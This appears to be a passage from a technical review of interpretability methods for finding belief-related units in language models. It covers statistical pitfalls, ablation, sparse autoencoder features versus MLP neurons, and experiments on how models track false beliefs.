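A copy of Falcon-40B with random weights would be a useful baseline for the belief study. One story about the wallet includes the words "fell on the floor" and the other "no one has touched", and even random attention carries some information about the words. If a classifier could sort the stories well using the random copy, that part of the 81% accuracy would be little evidence of what the model had learned.

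### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Researchers often select responsive units and then measure how strongly those units respond. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warn against using the same data for both steps, which they call double dipping. Some units are selected partly because of noise in the data, and the same noise then inflates their measured response.

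With 38 trials of each type, a dimension has to differ by about 0.45 standard deviations between types to pass the test at the 0.05 level. If nothing in the layer responds to belief, the dimensions that pass still differ by about 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the largest difference among 8,192 dimensions is about 0.9. On new stories, the average difference for the selected dimensions would be zero.

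In the belief study, the responsive dimensions differed by 0.60 standard units on correctly sorted trials. The same trials were used to select those dimensions, so much of this difference could come from the selection.

Selection can also distort comparisons that look unrelated to it. The website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows a simulation with four conditions, A to D. The researchers picked a brain region because it responded more to A than to D, then compared its responses to A and B. The difference was significant at the 0.01 level, even though A and B had the same true effect. The distortion disappeared when they picked the region with independent data.

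*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with recorded cells. Suppose a treatment has no overall effect on their firing, and a researcher splits them into low-firing and high-firing groups using their rates before the treatment. The low-firing cells will tend to fire more afterwards and the high-firing cells less, because the earlier rates were partly due to chance variation that doesn't repeat.

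Using the same data twice is sometimes valid. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues against a blanket ban, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues make an exception for results that are independent of the selection. For example, picking the dimensions with the highest average over all 76 trials, ignoring the labels, would not favour dimensions that separate true from false beliefs.

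The human study is partly exposed to this problem. Jamali and colleagues tested their population classifier on trials they had not used to train it, but they seem to have chosen the 49 cells using all the standard belief trials. The 78% accuracy is therefore probably too high, but it is unlikely to be far off, because accuracy was 77% when they replaced the standard true-belief trials with those in which Tom watches through the window.

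The localizer studies mostly avoid circularity. AlKhamissi and colleagues, for example, chose language units with one set of sentences, then measured how much removing them hurt performance on separate benchmarks.

### Ranking units and removing them

Testing on held-out data gives a fair measure of how much information the chosen units carry, but it cannot show that the model uses that information. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested how much the information that units carry can differ from the information the model uses. They ranked the 768 dimensions of multilingual BERT's hidden states by how informative they were about grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender, across 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

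One of the three rankings used the weights of a linear classifier. Another added dimensions one at a time, according to how much each helped a classifier that assumes normally distributed values. The simplest ranked dimensions by the difference between their average values for two groups, such as masculine and feminine words, much as the belief study compares two types of trial.

Researchers had usually judged a ranking by the accuracy of its own classifier on the top few dimensions. Antverg and Belinkov swapped rankings between classifiers and found that high accuracy can reflect a good classifier rather than a good choice of dimensions. In about half of the combinations, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking.

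They then set dimensions inside the model to zero. In most combinations, they could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 without making the model predict more wrong words, and the choice of ranking made no clear difference. After they removed 600 or 700, the model mostly produced meaningless punctuation.

Shifting the values worked much better than zeroing them. Each shift added a multiple of the difference between the dimension's average for the other gender and its average for the current one. In layer 2, shifting the top 50 dimensions for Spanish gender made the model choose the same word in the wrong gender 37% of the time. Zeroing the same 50 never did this, and caused errors of any kind only 1% of the time.

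Ranking dimensions by the simple difference in averages gave the best results in most of these interventions, although it had been the weaker ranking for classifiers. The ranking was also consistent across languages. Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 dimensions for number, compared with 13 expected by chance. These results support the single-unit test, because they show that a crude comparison of averages can pick out dimensions that a model uses. They also suggest a better experiment on beliefs, which would shift the responsive dimensions towards their true-belief values and check whether the model changes its answer about where Charles will look.

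Most ablation studies compare the chosen units with an equal number of random ones. If removing the chosen units does more harm, the number of units removed can't explain the difference. But there could be other explanations, such as the chosen units having larger values. Zeroing one outlier dimension with a value of 20 moves the activation vector as far as zeroing 400 dimensions with a value of 1, since 20² = 400. A fairer control would use random units whose values have similar average sizes and variances.

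Comparing the chosen units with random sets cannot show that they serve one task in particular unless other tasks are tested too. The number of random sets also limits how low the p-value can be. If ablating the chosen set does more harm than ablating any of 20 random sets, the p-value is 1/21, but with only five random sets it could not be lower than 1/6.

A failed ablation is also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either one alone changes nothing, although the output depends entirely on the two together. This kind of redundancy is one possible reason Jamaa and colleagues found no special harm from removing theory-of-mind units.

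### Why 23% of cells and 6.3% of dimensions are not comparable

Jamali and colleagues compare the 23% of cells that were responsive in the human study with the percentages of responsive units in language models. These figures come from different tests. For the cells, the team halved the usual significance threshold to 0.025 because it tested each cell on both beliefs and photographs, but it did not correct for the number of cells.

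About 5 of the 212 cells should pass by chance. In fact, 49 passed, so perhaps one in nine of the responsive cells is a false positive. Of the 8,192 dimensions, anywhere from almost none to about 410 could pass by chance, depending on the correlation within pairs.

Cells and language models also differ in their noise. If a person hears the same story twice, a cell will probably fire a different number of times. A language model produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding, so its only noise comes from differences between the stories. The pairing therefore matters much more for the model than for the cells.

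Both percentages also depend on the number of trials. Suppose every unit in a layer really does respond differently to true and false beliefs, by 0.2 standard deviations. With 38 independent trials of each type, about 14% of the units would pass at the 0.05 level. With 380 of each type, about 79% of the same model's units would pass. A higher percentage can therefore result from a stronger response, a larger experiment or a more sensitive test.

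The 212 cells are a sample of convenience, limited to those that five electrodes happened to reach and could separate clearly. If the cells were independent, the 95% margin of error would put the true share in that tissue between about 17% and 29%. But they came from 17 recording sessions in 11 people, and cells from the same session may resemble one another. Even a correlation of 0.1 within sessions would widen the range to about 15% to 31%. The share was similar in participants' first and second sessions, at 27% and 24%.

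The 8,192 dimensions are all the dimensions in the layer, so there is no sampling error from the choice of dimensions, and the uncertainty comes from the choice of stories. The team also picked this layer for its high share of responsive dimensions, which is like recording from 61 brain areas and reporting only the most responsive one. Across all 61 sets of hidden states in Falcon-40B, the share can be at most about 5.4%, because nine sets had no responsive dimensions and none of the others exceeded 6.3%. No corresponding figure exists for the human brain because the team recorded from only one region.

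## Sparse features tested against MLP neurons and untrained networks

A percentage of responsive units is hard to interpret whatever the units are, so better units would not fix the comparison with the 23% of cells. They could still provide a better counterpart to a belief cell. Sparse features are the leading candidates, but to get them researchers have to train a second network, which only approximates the model. Training it is worthwhile only if the features do better than the MLP neurons the model already has and reflect something the model learned.

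### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues compared MLP neurons with SAE features by looking for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to perform a task. The task here was making a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does" rather than "do".

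For each sentence, the team took the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. Call this difference m. They then replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average value and measured m again. They also did the reverse, replacing the circuit and leaving the rest intact. Two ratios summarise the results:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

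Here m_full comes from the intact model, m_none from the model with every unit set to its average, m_circuit from the circuit alone, and m_rest from everything except the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 (lower is better, despite the name). Suppose the intact model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the fully averaged model scores them equally. If the gap is 3.6 points for the circuit alone and 0.4 for the rest of the model, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

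Both ratios are necessary because models can be redundant. If a model does the same job in two separate places, a circuit containing one copy has a perfect faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, because the other copy still works when the circuit is removed.

### Choosing the units

The team could not test every possible circuit, so it estimated each unit's effect on m and kept the units with the highest estimates. Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a unit by the gradient at a single point. This estimate is inaccurate if the gradient varies as the unit changes. Suppose a unit rises from 0 to 2 but affects the output only above 1, so the output rises by 1. The gradient is 0 at the start and 1 at the end, which gives an estimate of either 0 or 2. Integrated gradients, a standard remedy, averages the gradient over several steps between the two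 values. The average here is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct answer of 1.

Integrated gradients is slow and can be noisy in deep models, so Arora and colleagues also used RelP, which computes the gradient once, on a simplified copy of the model. This copy fixes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation and the nonlinear part of each MLP neuron at the values they had on the sentence in question. The rest is linear except for one multiplication, because each MLP neuron in a Llama model is a product of two numbers. If these are 3 and 4, the output is 12, but multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. RelP corrects this double counting by halving the gradient at this multiplication. The final tests of faithfulness and completeness all use the original model.

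### Two hundred MLP neurons

The team chose circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 others. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made from coordinates of the MLP output. Earlier comparisons had often treated MLP outputs as "neurons" and concluded that neurons were much worse units than SAE features. But the MLP output, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis.

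SAE features still had a small advantage over MLP neurons with integrated gradients, but RelP eliminated it. With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with about 459,000 of them per token. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models, where a larger SAE dictionary did not significantly change circuit size. The comparison somewhat favored the SAE circuits, because they could include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra unit, and MLP neurons have no such error.

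In a harder variant, the attribution method used only single sentences instead of pairs. Circuits built from MLP neurons were again considerably smaller than those built from the alternatives, including residual stream dimensions. This is direct evidence that a model's computation is easier to isolate in MLP neurons than in the units used in the belief study.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons for this question and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. When the team suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state.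 For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital. Lindsey and others had earlier used learned sparse features to find the same steps in a different model.

These results show that small sets of MLP neurons control some behaviours, but not that each neuron has one meaning. In a set of sentences about parents and athletes, a neuron that also responds to Korean text looks as selective as one that doesn't. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons on varied text and found most impossible to interpret, so the two findings don't conflict. The models also differ, and Arora and colleagues suggest that newer MLP designs may favour sparser activity.

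The agreement task is also narrow. It depends on one property with two values, and the test sentences follow the same templates as the sentences used to choose the neurons. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Applied to beliefs, their method could find the neurons that make a model answer "table" instead of "cupboard". Testing whether any of those neurons responds specifically to false beliefs would still require the photograph stories and the other controls from the human study.

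### Training a model to have few connections

Researchers can also try to build a model whose own units are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

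They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other unit held at its average value. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

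Limiting the number of connections also privileges the native axes of the residual stream. Rotating a sparse model would preserve its output but not its sparsity, since the Hadamard rotation, for example, turns one connection into four. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights raised the kurtosis of the residual stream, and that single dimensions could have clear meanings. In one circuit, the size of dimension 1,249 tracks how deeply a list is nested inside other lists.

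That circuit also led to a correct prediction about the whole model. The circuit measures nesting by averaging over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The whole model did make mistakes on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

A dimension can therefore be a sensible unit in a model trained this way, but Falcon-40B and the other models in the belief study were not trained this way. The method is also very inefficient, and Gao and colleagues think models trained with it are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They had trouble keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

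Searching for the smallest circuit can also produce one that the model doesn't use. In February 2026, an independent replication with models trained on simple stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It also raised doubts about what those circuits show, because the search found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 units.

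In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with the pronoun for the first person named. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, and it often found a circuit that failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. The replication set unused units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Arora and colleagues rank neurons by estimated effect instead of searching directly for the set with the best score, so their circuits should be less prone to this failure.

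### Sparse features of untrained models

An SAE that finds learned concepts should find far fewer of them in an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of versions with random weights. Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same average and variance as the trained ones, either with or without the trained token vectors. As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that even repeats of the same word had different vectors.

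They scored 100 features from each SAE. As in the earlier studies, a language model described each feature. It then received passages with some words marked and judged whether those words activated the feature. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained models about equally well in many settings. The scores separated trained from random versions better in the smallest models than in the large ones that researchers most want to understand. The result for small models agrees with an earlier one from Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer transformer.

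The sparse structure of language probably explains much of this. Most words are rare, each has its own vector, and a random network can preserve that structure. A feature that responds only to the word "wallet" is easy to describe and gets a high score, even though the network needed no training to produce it.

Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens activate each feature. If pᵢ is token i's share of the feature's total activation, the entropy is

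H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to ten tokens has an entropy of 2.3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

The result is stronger evidence against the score than against SAEs. Heap and colleagues say that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but that average scores can't show which ones. Interventions provide separate evidence. For example, clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature made a trained model describe itself as the bridge, which an untrained network could not do.

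A feature-level belief study can avoid selecting features that respond to single words by measuring activations only on the question, which has the same words in both versions. It would still need a copy of the model with random weights as a baseline.

### Split, absorbed and missing features

The San Francisco example showed that a larger dictionary can split one feature into several. This would make a search for belief features less sensitive. Suppose a feature for mistaken beliefs splits into four, each active in about 10 of the 38 story pairs. Even if one of the four is more active in the false-belief version of all 10 pairs, the smallest p-value a sign test can give is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.002. That would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for more than 25 features.

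Absorption is a less obvious problem, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases where both apply. Suppose the model has one direction for mistaken beliefs and a perpendicular one for lost wallets, each with strength 1, and every lost wallet in the training text comes with a mistaken belief. Two separate features need a total activation of 2 to represent such a text. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions represents it equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The SAE's sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined feature. The general feature for mistaken beliefs does not activate on the wallet stories, although the model still represents the mistake.

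One response is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns a series of nested dictionaries, the smallest of which has to approximate the activations on its own. A general feature in the smallest dictionary therefore has to stay active even when a more specific feature in a larger one could replace it. Another response is to analyse groups of features instead of single ones, so that it matters less how a concept is divided among them, but this no longer provides a single unit to compare with a cell.

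The choice of features can also depend on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose state their main finding in the title of a 2026 conference paper, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Some features do recur, such as the closely matching Arabic script features that Bricken and colleagues had found in two separately trained models. But a belief feature that appears in only one of several dictionaries might be an accident of that dictionary's training. MLP neurons may be hard to interpret, but they are part of the model itself, so everyone who studies the model examines the same ones.

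Dictionaries also miss part of the activations, up to 35% of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet. A rare or weak belief signal could be in the missing part, and then no feature would pass the test even though the model represents the belief. A classifier trained on the complete activations could still find the signal.

### Simple baselines for steering and probing

Steering means changing a model's activations to make it write in a particular way. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and others, some of whom later wrote the MLP neuron paper, published a steering benchmark called AxBench. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and the method being tested has to bring in an unrelated concept such as baseball. Another language model rates the answer as 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic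 mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. SAE features did worse than simple baselines, and telling the model to include the concept worked much better than any change to its activations.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs because it relied on poor labels. Like most published labels, they came from a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. They measured how often each feature was active in each post, then found the tag that this activity predicted best. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, removed features with little estimated effect on the model's output, and took the 50 best matches from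 each forum.

Features chosen and labelled this way steered Gemma 2 9B far better than in the original benchmark. In several settings they came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a few small extra matrices. They still did not match prompting overall, although most of the gap closed on the rating for including the concept. Removing the step that estimated each feature's effect made little difference, so the labels alone were a surprisingly good guide to what a feature does.

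Besides improving the labels, Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature, where AxBench had used one for all of them. The features they selected also steered better than random ones, even with their original labels. The comparison with prompting is less relevant to the search for units, because a prompt does not identify anything inside the model. The more relevant result is that the same kind of dictionary can look useless or useful depending on who labels its features and how.

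Sparse dictionaries have also disappointed in probing, which trains a classifier to read some property from a model's activations. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and others as evidence that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries. The belief study provides a supervised baseline in Falcon-40B, where logistic regression on all 8,192 dimensions distinguished true from false beliefs with 81% accuracy. A single sparse feature can be interesting without beating that baseline, because the regression can use every dimension. But if the best feature reaches only 60% on new stories, most of what the model represents about the stories is outside that feature.

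### Matching sparse features to brain scans

Several studies have used sparse features to predict brain activity, and their advantage over ordinary dimensions has mostly been that they are easier to interpret. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used scans of eight people who each heard 200 sentences three times. For every voxel, they compared predictions from the 2,304 residual-stream dimensions of Gemma 2 2B with predictions from a Matryoshka SAE with about 32,000 features. Both sets of predictions also used the sentence's surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns its words lower probability.

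The two sets of units predicted the scans about equally well. This is expected because a regression can combine dimensions to read out any direction in the stream. But the sparse model needed only about 18 features per voxel, and people could interpret many of them. Voxels that preferred abstract sentences responded more when a feature for emotions was active and less when a feature for scenery was active. The scenery feature appeared in 156 of the 160 models fitted to these voxels.

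One result relates to theory of mind. The team found a group of 32 voxels that responded to content about people, including relationships, actions and possessive pronouns. They took the ten features that best described this group and looked for the same pattern in 1,490 other voxels, without using the voxels' locations. In the five participants in whom the pattern was common enough to analyse, 143 of 178 matching voxels (80%) lay in the part of the left temporoparietal junction that theory-of-mind tasks typically activate, compared with only 23% of voxels that the ten features predicted well but in a different pattern.

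A single dimension would be unlikely to reveal such a pattern, so sparse features have an advantage here. But Lepori and colleagues did not run a theory-of-mind localizer on these participants, and none of the features represents a false belief. A sentence about somebody's relationships can activate these features whether or not anyone in it is mistaken.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B and compared their features with brain scans of eight people listening to stories. They sorted the features into types, such as semantic and syntactic. The semantic features alone predicted the scans with a correlation of 0.285, which they report as 94% of the best performance. The part of the models' activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct had a correlation of only 0.031, so it seems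 to matter little for predicting the scans.

They also used earlier brain research to predict which regions should respond to five kinds of meaning, including emotional, spatial and social content. The predicted and observed patterns had a rank correlation of 0.72. As in Lepori and colleagues' study, this links categories of features to regions containing many thousands of cells, not one feature to one cell. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) describes a more direct comparison for vision models. It matches SAE features to voxels without fitting a separate prediction model, but each voxel still contains many cells.

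### Searching a dictionary for belief

A researcher who searches a dictionary for belief features tests far more units than the belief study did in one layer. Suppose the test counts the pairs in which a unit is more active in the false-belief story, and treats a count far above or below half of the 38 pairs as evidence of a response. The table shows how consistent a unit must be to pass at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction.

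| Units tested | Expected to pass by chance at a 5% rate | Pairs that must agree after correction |
|---|---|---|
| One unit chosen in advance | 0.05 | 26 of 38 |
| 8,192 dimensions in a layer of Falcon-40B | 410 | 33 of 38 |
| 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 23,000 | 35 of 38 |
| 1 million SAE features | 50,000 | 36 of 38 |
| 34 million SAE features | 1.7 million | 37 of 38 |

The problem is smaller than it appears from the table because features are sparse, and most are never active on the stories. Researchers can drop those without looking at which stories involve false beliefs, so dropping them does not bias the test. With fewer than 300 active features per token, as in Claude 3 Sonnet, a ten-word question and 76 stories would leave at most about 228,000 features, and probably far fewer, because the same ones recur. Researchers could run far fewer tests by choosing a handful of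 features using half of the stories and testing only those on the other half.

Searching the labels for "belief" requires far fewer tests than checking every feature, but the result then depends on the labels. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 sort their features into categories, and human annotators moved 11% of the features GPT-4 had called semantic to another category. One of their social features is active on the word "believed" in "she believed that he". Such a feature might respond equally to true beliefs, false beliefs and any other use of the word.

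Averaging can also change what a feature measures. Two of the features that Lepori and colleagues often found useful for predicting brain activity are active only on a sentence's first token. Their average activation over the sentence falls as the number of tokens rises, so it measures sentence length. If the researchers in the belief study averaged over the whole text and one kind of story were consistently longer, a feature like this could separate the two kinds, even if its dictionary label related to people.

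## What belief experiments find beyond single dimensions

Four studies of how language models handle belief stories examined directions, subspaces (sets of directions), single weights and attention heads rather than single dimensions of the residual stream. All four also altered these units to see whether the model's answers changed, which Jamali and colleagues (2023) did not do.

### Directions for what a character believes

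In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The statement is that the pitcher contains almond milk, or that it contains oat milk. Together, these variations cover all four combinations of the statement being true or false in fact and true or false according to Noor.

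Researchers trained two linear classifiers on each attention head's output at the last token, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other to predict whether Noor would think it was true. The classifiers predicted the truth well from many heads. They predicted Noor's opinion no better than chance from most heads, but scored over 80% on validation data from a group of heads in the middle layers.

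Noor agrees with the statement if she saw the swap and the statement is true, or if she missed the swap and the statement is false. As in the earlier example of the mixed cell, a weighted sum of separate signals for "she saw it" and "it is true" can get only three of the four cases right, or 75%. Heads that score well above 75% probably carry the combination of the two.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Zhu and colleagues added

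α × σ × θ

to the outputs of the most accurate heads, where θ is a direction from a classifier, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is a chosen strength. The best direction pointed towards "Noor believes it, but it is false". It raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66% and lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. Random directions had almost no effect. The share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, so the change was more than a general bias towards false-belief answers. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share with both versions right went only from 37% to 38%, which does look like such a bias.

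The directions from belief questions also improved Mistral's accuracy in predicting what a misinformed character would do, from 30% to 40%. But the experiment didn't include stories about outdated photographs, so the directions could represent outdated information in general rather than beliefs specifically.

### Following a belief through the layers

A direction that changes the answer doesn't explain how the model arrived at it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The model seems to answer it as follows:

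1. It labels each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are each "first". The researchers call these labels ordering IDs, and they found the ones for people and containers in layers 20 to 34.
2. It copies the labels of Bob and the bottle to the position of the word "beer", next to the label of beer itself. They are there by layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question names Bob and the bottle, it copies their labels to the last token as well.
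4. Attention heads at the last token look for an earlier position with matching labels. They find it at "beer" and bring back that drink's label, "first".
5. Later heads use "first" to find the drink with that label and bring back the word itself, between layers 52 and 56.

The researchers call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks. They tested the last one by copying the vector at the final token from another story into the original. The right answer was coffee, the second drink, in the original story and tea, the first drink, in the other. When they copied the vector after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the vector already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories but is the first drink in the original, so the vector carried "first" at that stage and not "tea". They repeated this with 80 pairs of stories.

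A similar process handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The model forms a label at that sentence, in layers 10 to 23, and later uses it to add what Carla knows to what Bob knows. Between layers 24 and 31, changing the activations at only the sentence or only the question had no effect, but changing both did. This would be expected if attention has to match the two.

The lookbacks may solve the binding problem, because the matching labels specify who believes what. The labels also suggest how a dimension could pass a belief test without representing belief. In the story about Ned's apple, the right answer is the first place mentioned if he misses the fall and the second if he sees it, so a dimension that carried only "first" or "second" would take different values in the two versions.

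Most of these experiments concern ignorance more than false belief. The drinks never change, and the prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no information. Prakash and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on true and false beliefs in BigToM, the story collection that Zhu and colleagues used. The steps took place in similar layers, but the subspaces that carried the information differed significantly. A set of units found with one kind of story may therefore fail on another, even if the model solves both in the same way.

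### Weights that affect belief answers

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied an even smaller unit, the single weight. A version of the paper appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025. For each weight, they averaged the squared gradient over a set of belief stories to estimate how much a small change to the weight would harm the answers. They selected the most sensitive weights, excluded any that were also important for ordinary text, and replaced each remaining selected weight with the average of the other weights in the same matrix.

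In Llama 3 8B, changing about 0.003% of the weights lowered average accuracy on eight kinds of belief story from 62% to 49%. Changing the same number of random weights had almost no effect. The sensitive weights were concentrated in the parts of the attention heads that handle word position. Most of the models tested use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of numbers inside each head by an angle that depends on the token's position. Jamba, which doesn't use it, did slightly better after the change.

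These weights do not appear to be specific to beliefs. Changing them also made most models worse at repeating a text word for word and at a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After the change, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B rose from 88% to 96% accuracy on one kind of false-belief story but fell from 47% to 23% on one kind of true-belief story. In Stevens Institute of Technology's announcement of the journal version, Zhang, one of the researchers, says that models use their patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". A simpler reading is that belief stories require a model to track who did what and where, and that damaging this ability also affects many other tasks.

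### False beliefs, old photographs and copied lists

Unlike these three studies, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tested whether the units respond to beliefs in particular or to any record that no longer matches the world. It studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads, and repeated part of the work in Gemma-2-27B-it, which has 1,472.

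They wrote matching problems in three domains:

| Domain | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Alice sees Bob move the truck before she drives away. |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck, and then Bob moves it. | Bob moves the truck, and then a photographer takes a picture of it. |
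| Python code | `b` is a copy of list `a`, so a later change to `a` does not affect it. | `b` is another name for list `a`, so a later change to `a` affects both. |

The questions are where Alice would look for the truck, where the photograph shows it, and what list `b` now contains at a certain position. The code involves no people or story.

To find the heads that matter, the team ran the model on two prompts and replaced one head's output at the last token of the second prompt with its output from the first. The effect of the head is

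(margin after the replacement) − (margin before it)

where the margin is the model's score for the predicted new answer minus its score for the original answer. These scores, called logits, are on a scale where a difference of 1 multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by about 2.7.

The team varied whether the belief was out of date separately from what the right answer was. Suppose the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing it in the first prompt, and from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches in the second. The right answer is Elm Avenue in both. If a head carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, putting its output from the first prompt into the second should make the model favour the truck's old location, Juniper Lane. Transferring the output of a head that carries only the answer "Elm Avenue" would not have this effect.

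In Qwen, the heads that signal whether the belief is out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that retrieve the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two patterns of effects across all 1,920 heads correlated at only 0.21. When the belief and the answer changed together, the effects were almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with a correlation of 0.98 in Qwen and 0.99 in Gemma.

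The first group of heads was much the same in all three domains. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for code. Forty-nine heads had a significant effect for beliefs and 19 for photographs, after correction for the number of heads tested.

### Steering beliefs with photographs

Two domains could use the same heads but different signals within them. To test this, Sahin and colleagues took 22 of the belief heads and measured the average difference in output between out-of-date and up-to-date prompts for each head in each domain. They then added the differences from one domain to the heads while the model worked on another, scaled to the size normal for the new domain.

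| Prompts | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Each figure gives a direction's effect on the margin as a percentage of the effect of the domain's own direction, after subtracting the effect of a random direction. For belief prompts, the belief direction shifted the margin by 20.9 logits and the photograph direction by 23.2. Applying the same directions to the wrong heads shifted it by less than 1 logit. The 100% figures may be slightly too high because the team fitted and tested those directions on the same prompts. This does not affect the main result that a direction learned only from photographs changes answers about what a person believes.

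The signal appears to work by changing where the later heads attend. The team used half of the prompts to compute the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts in the residual stream after layer 41, then tested it on the other half. Adding four times this difference to true-belief prompts made the answer-retrieving heads attend more to the old location than to the current one. Accuracy fell from 93% to 64%, whereas it fell to 86% with a random direction of the same length and to 78% with a difference computed from shuffled labels. Restoring the heads' original queries, the vectors that determine where they attend, undid 58% of the effect on the margin.

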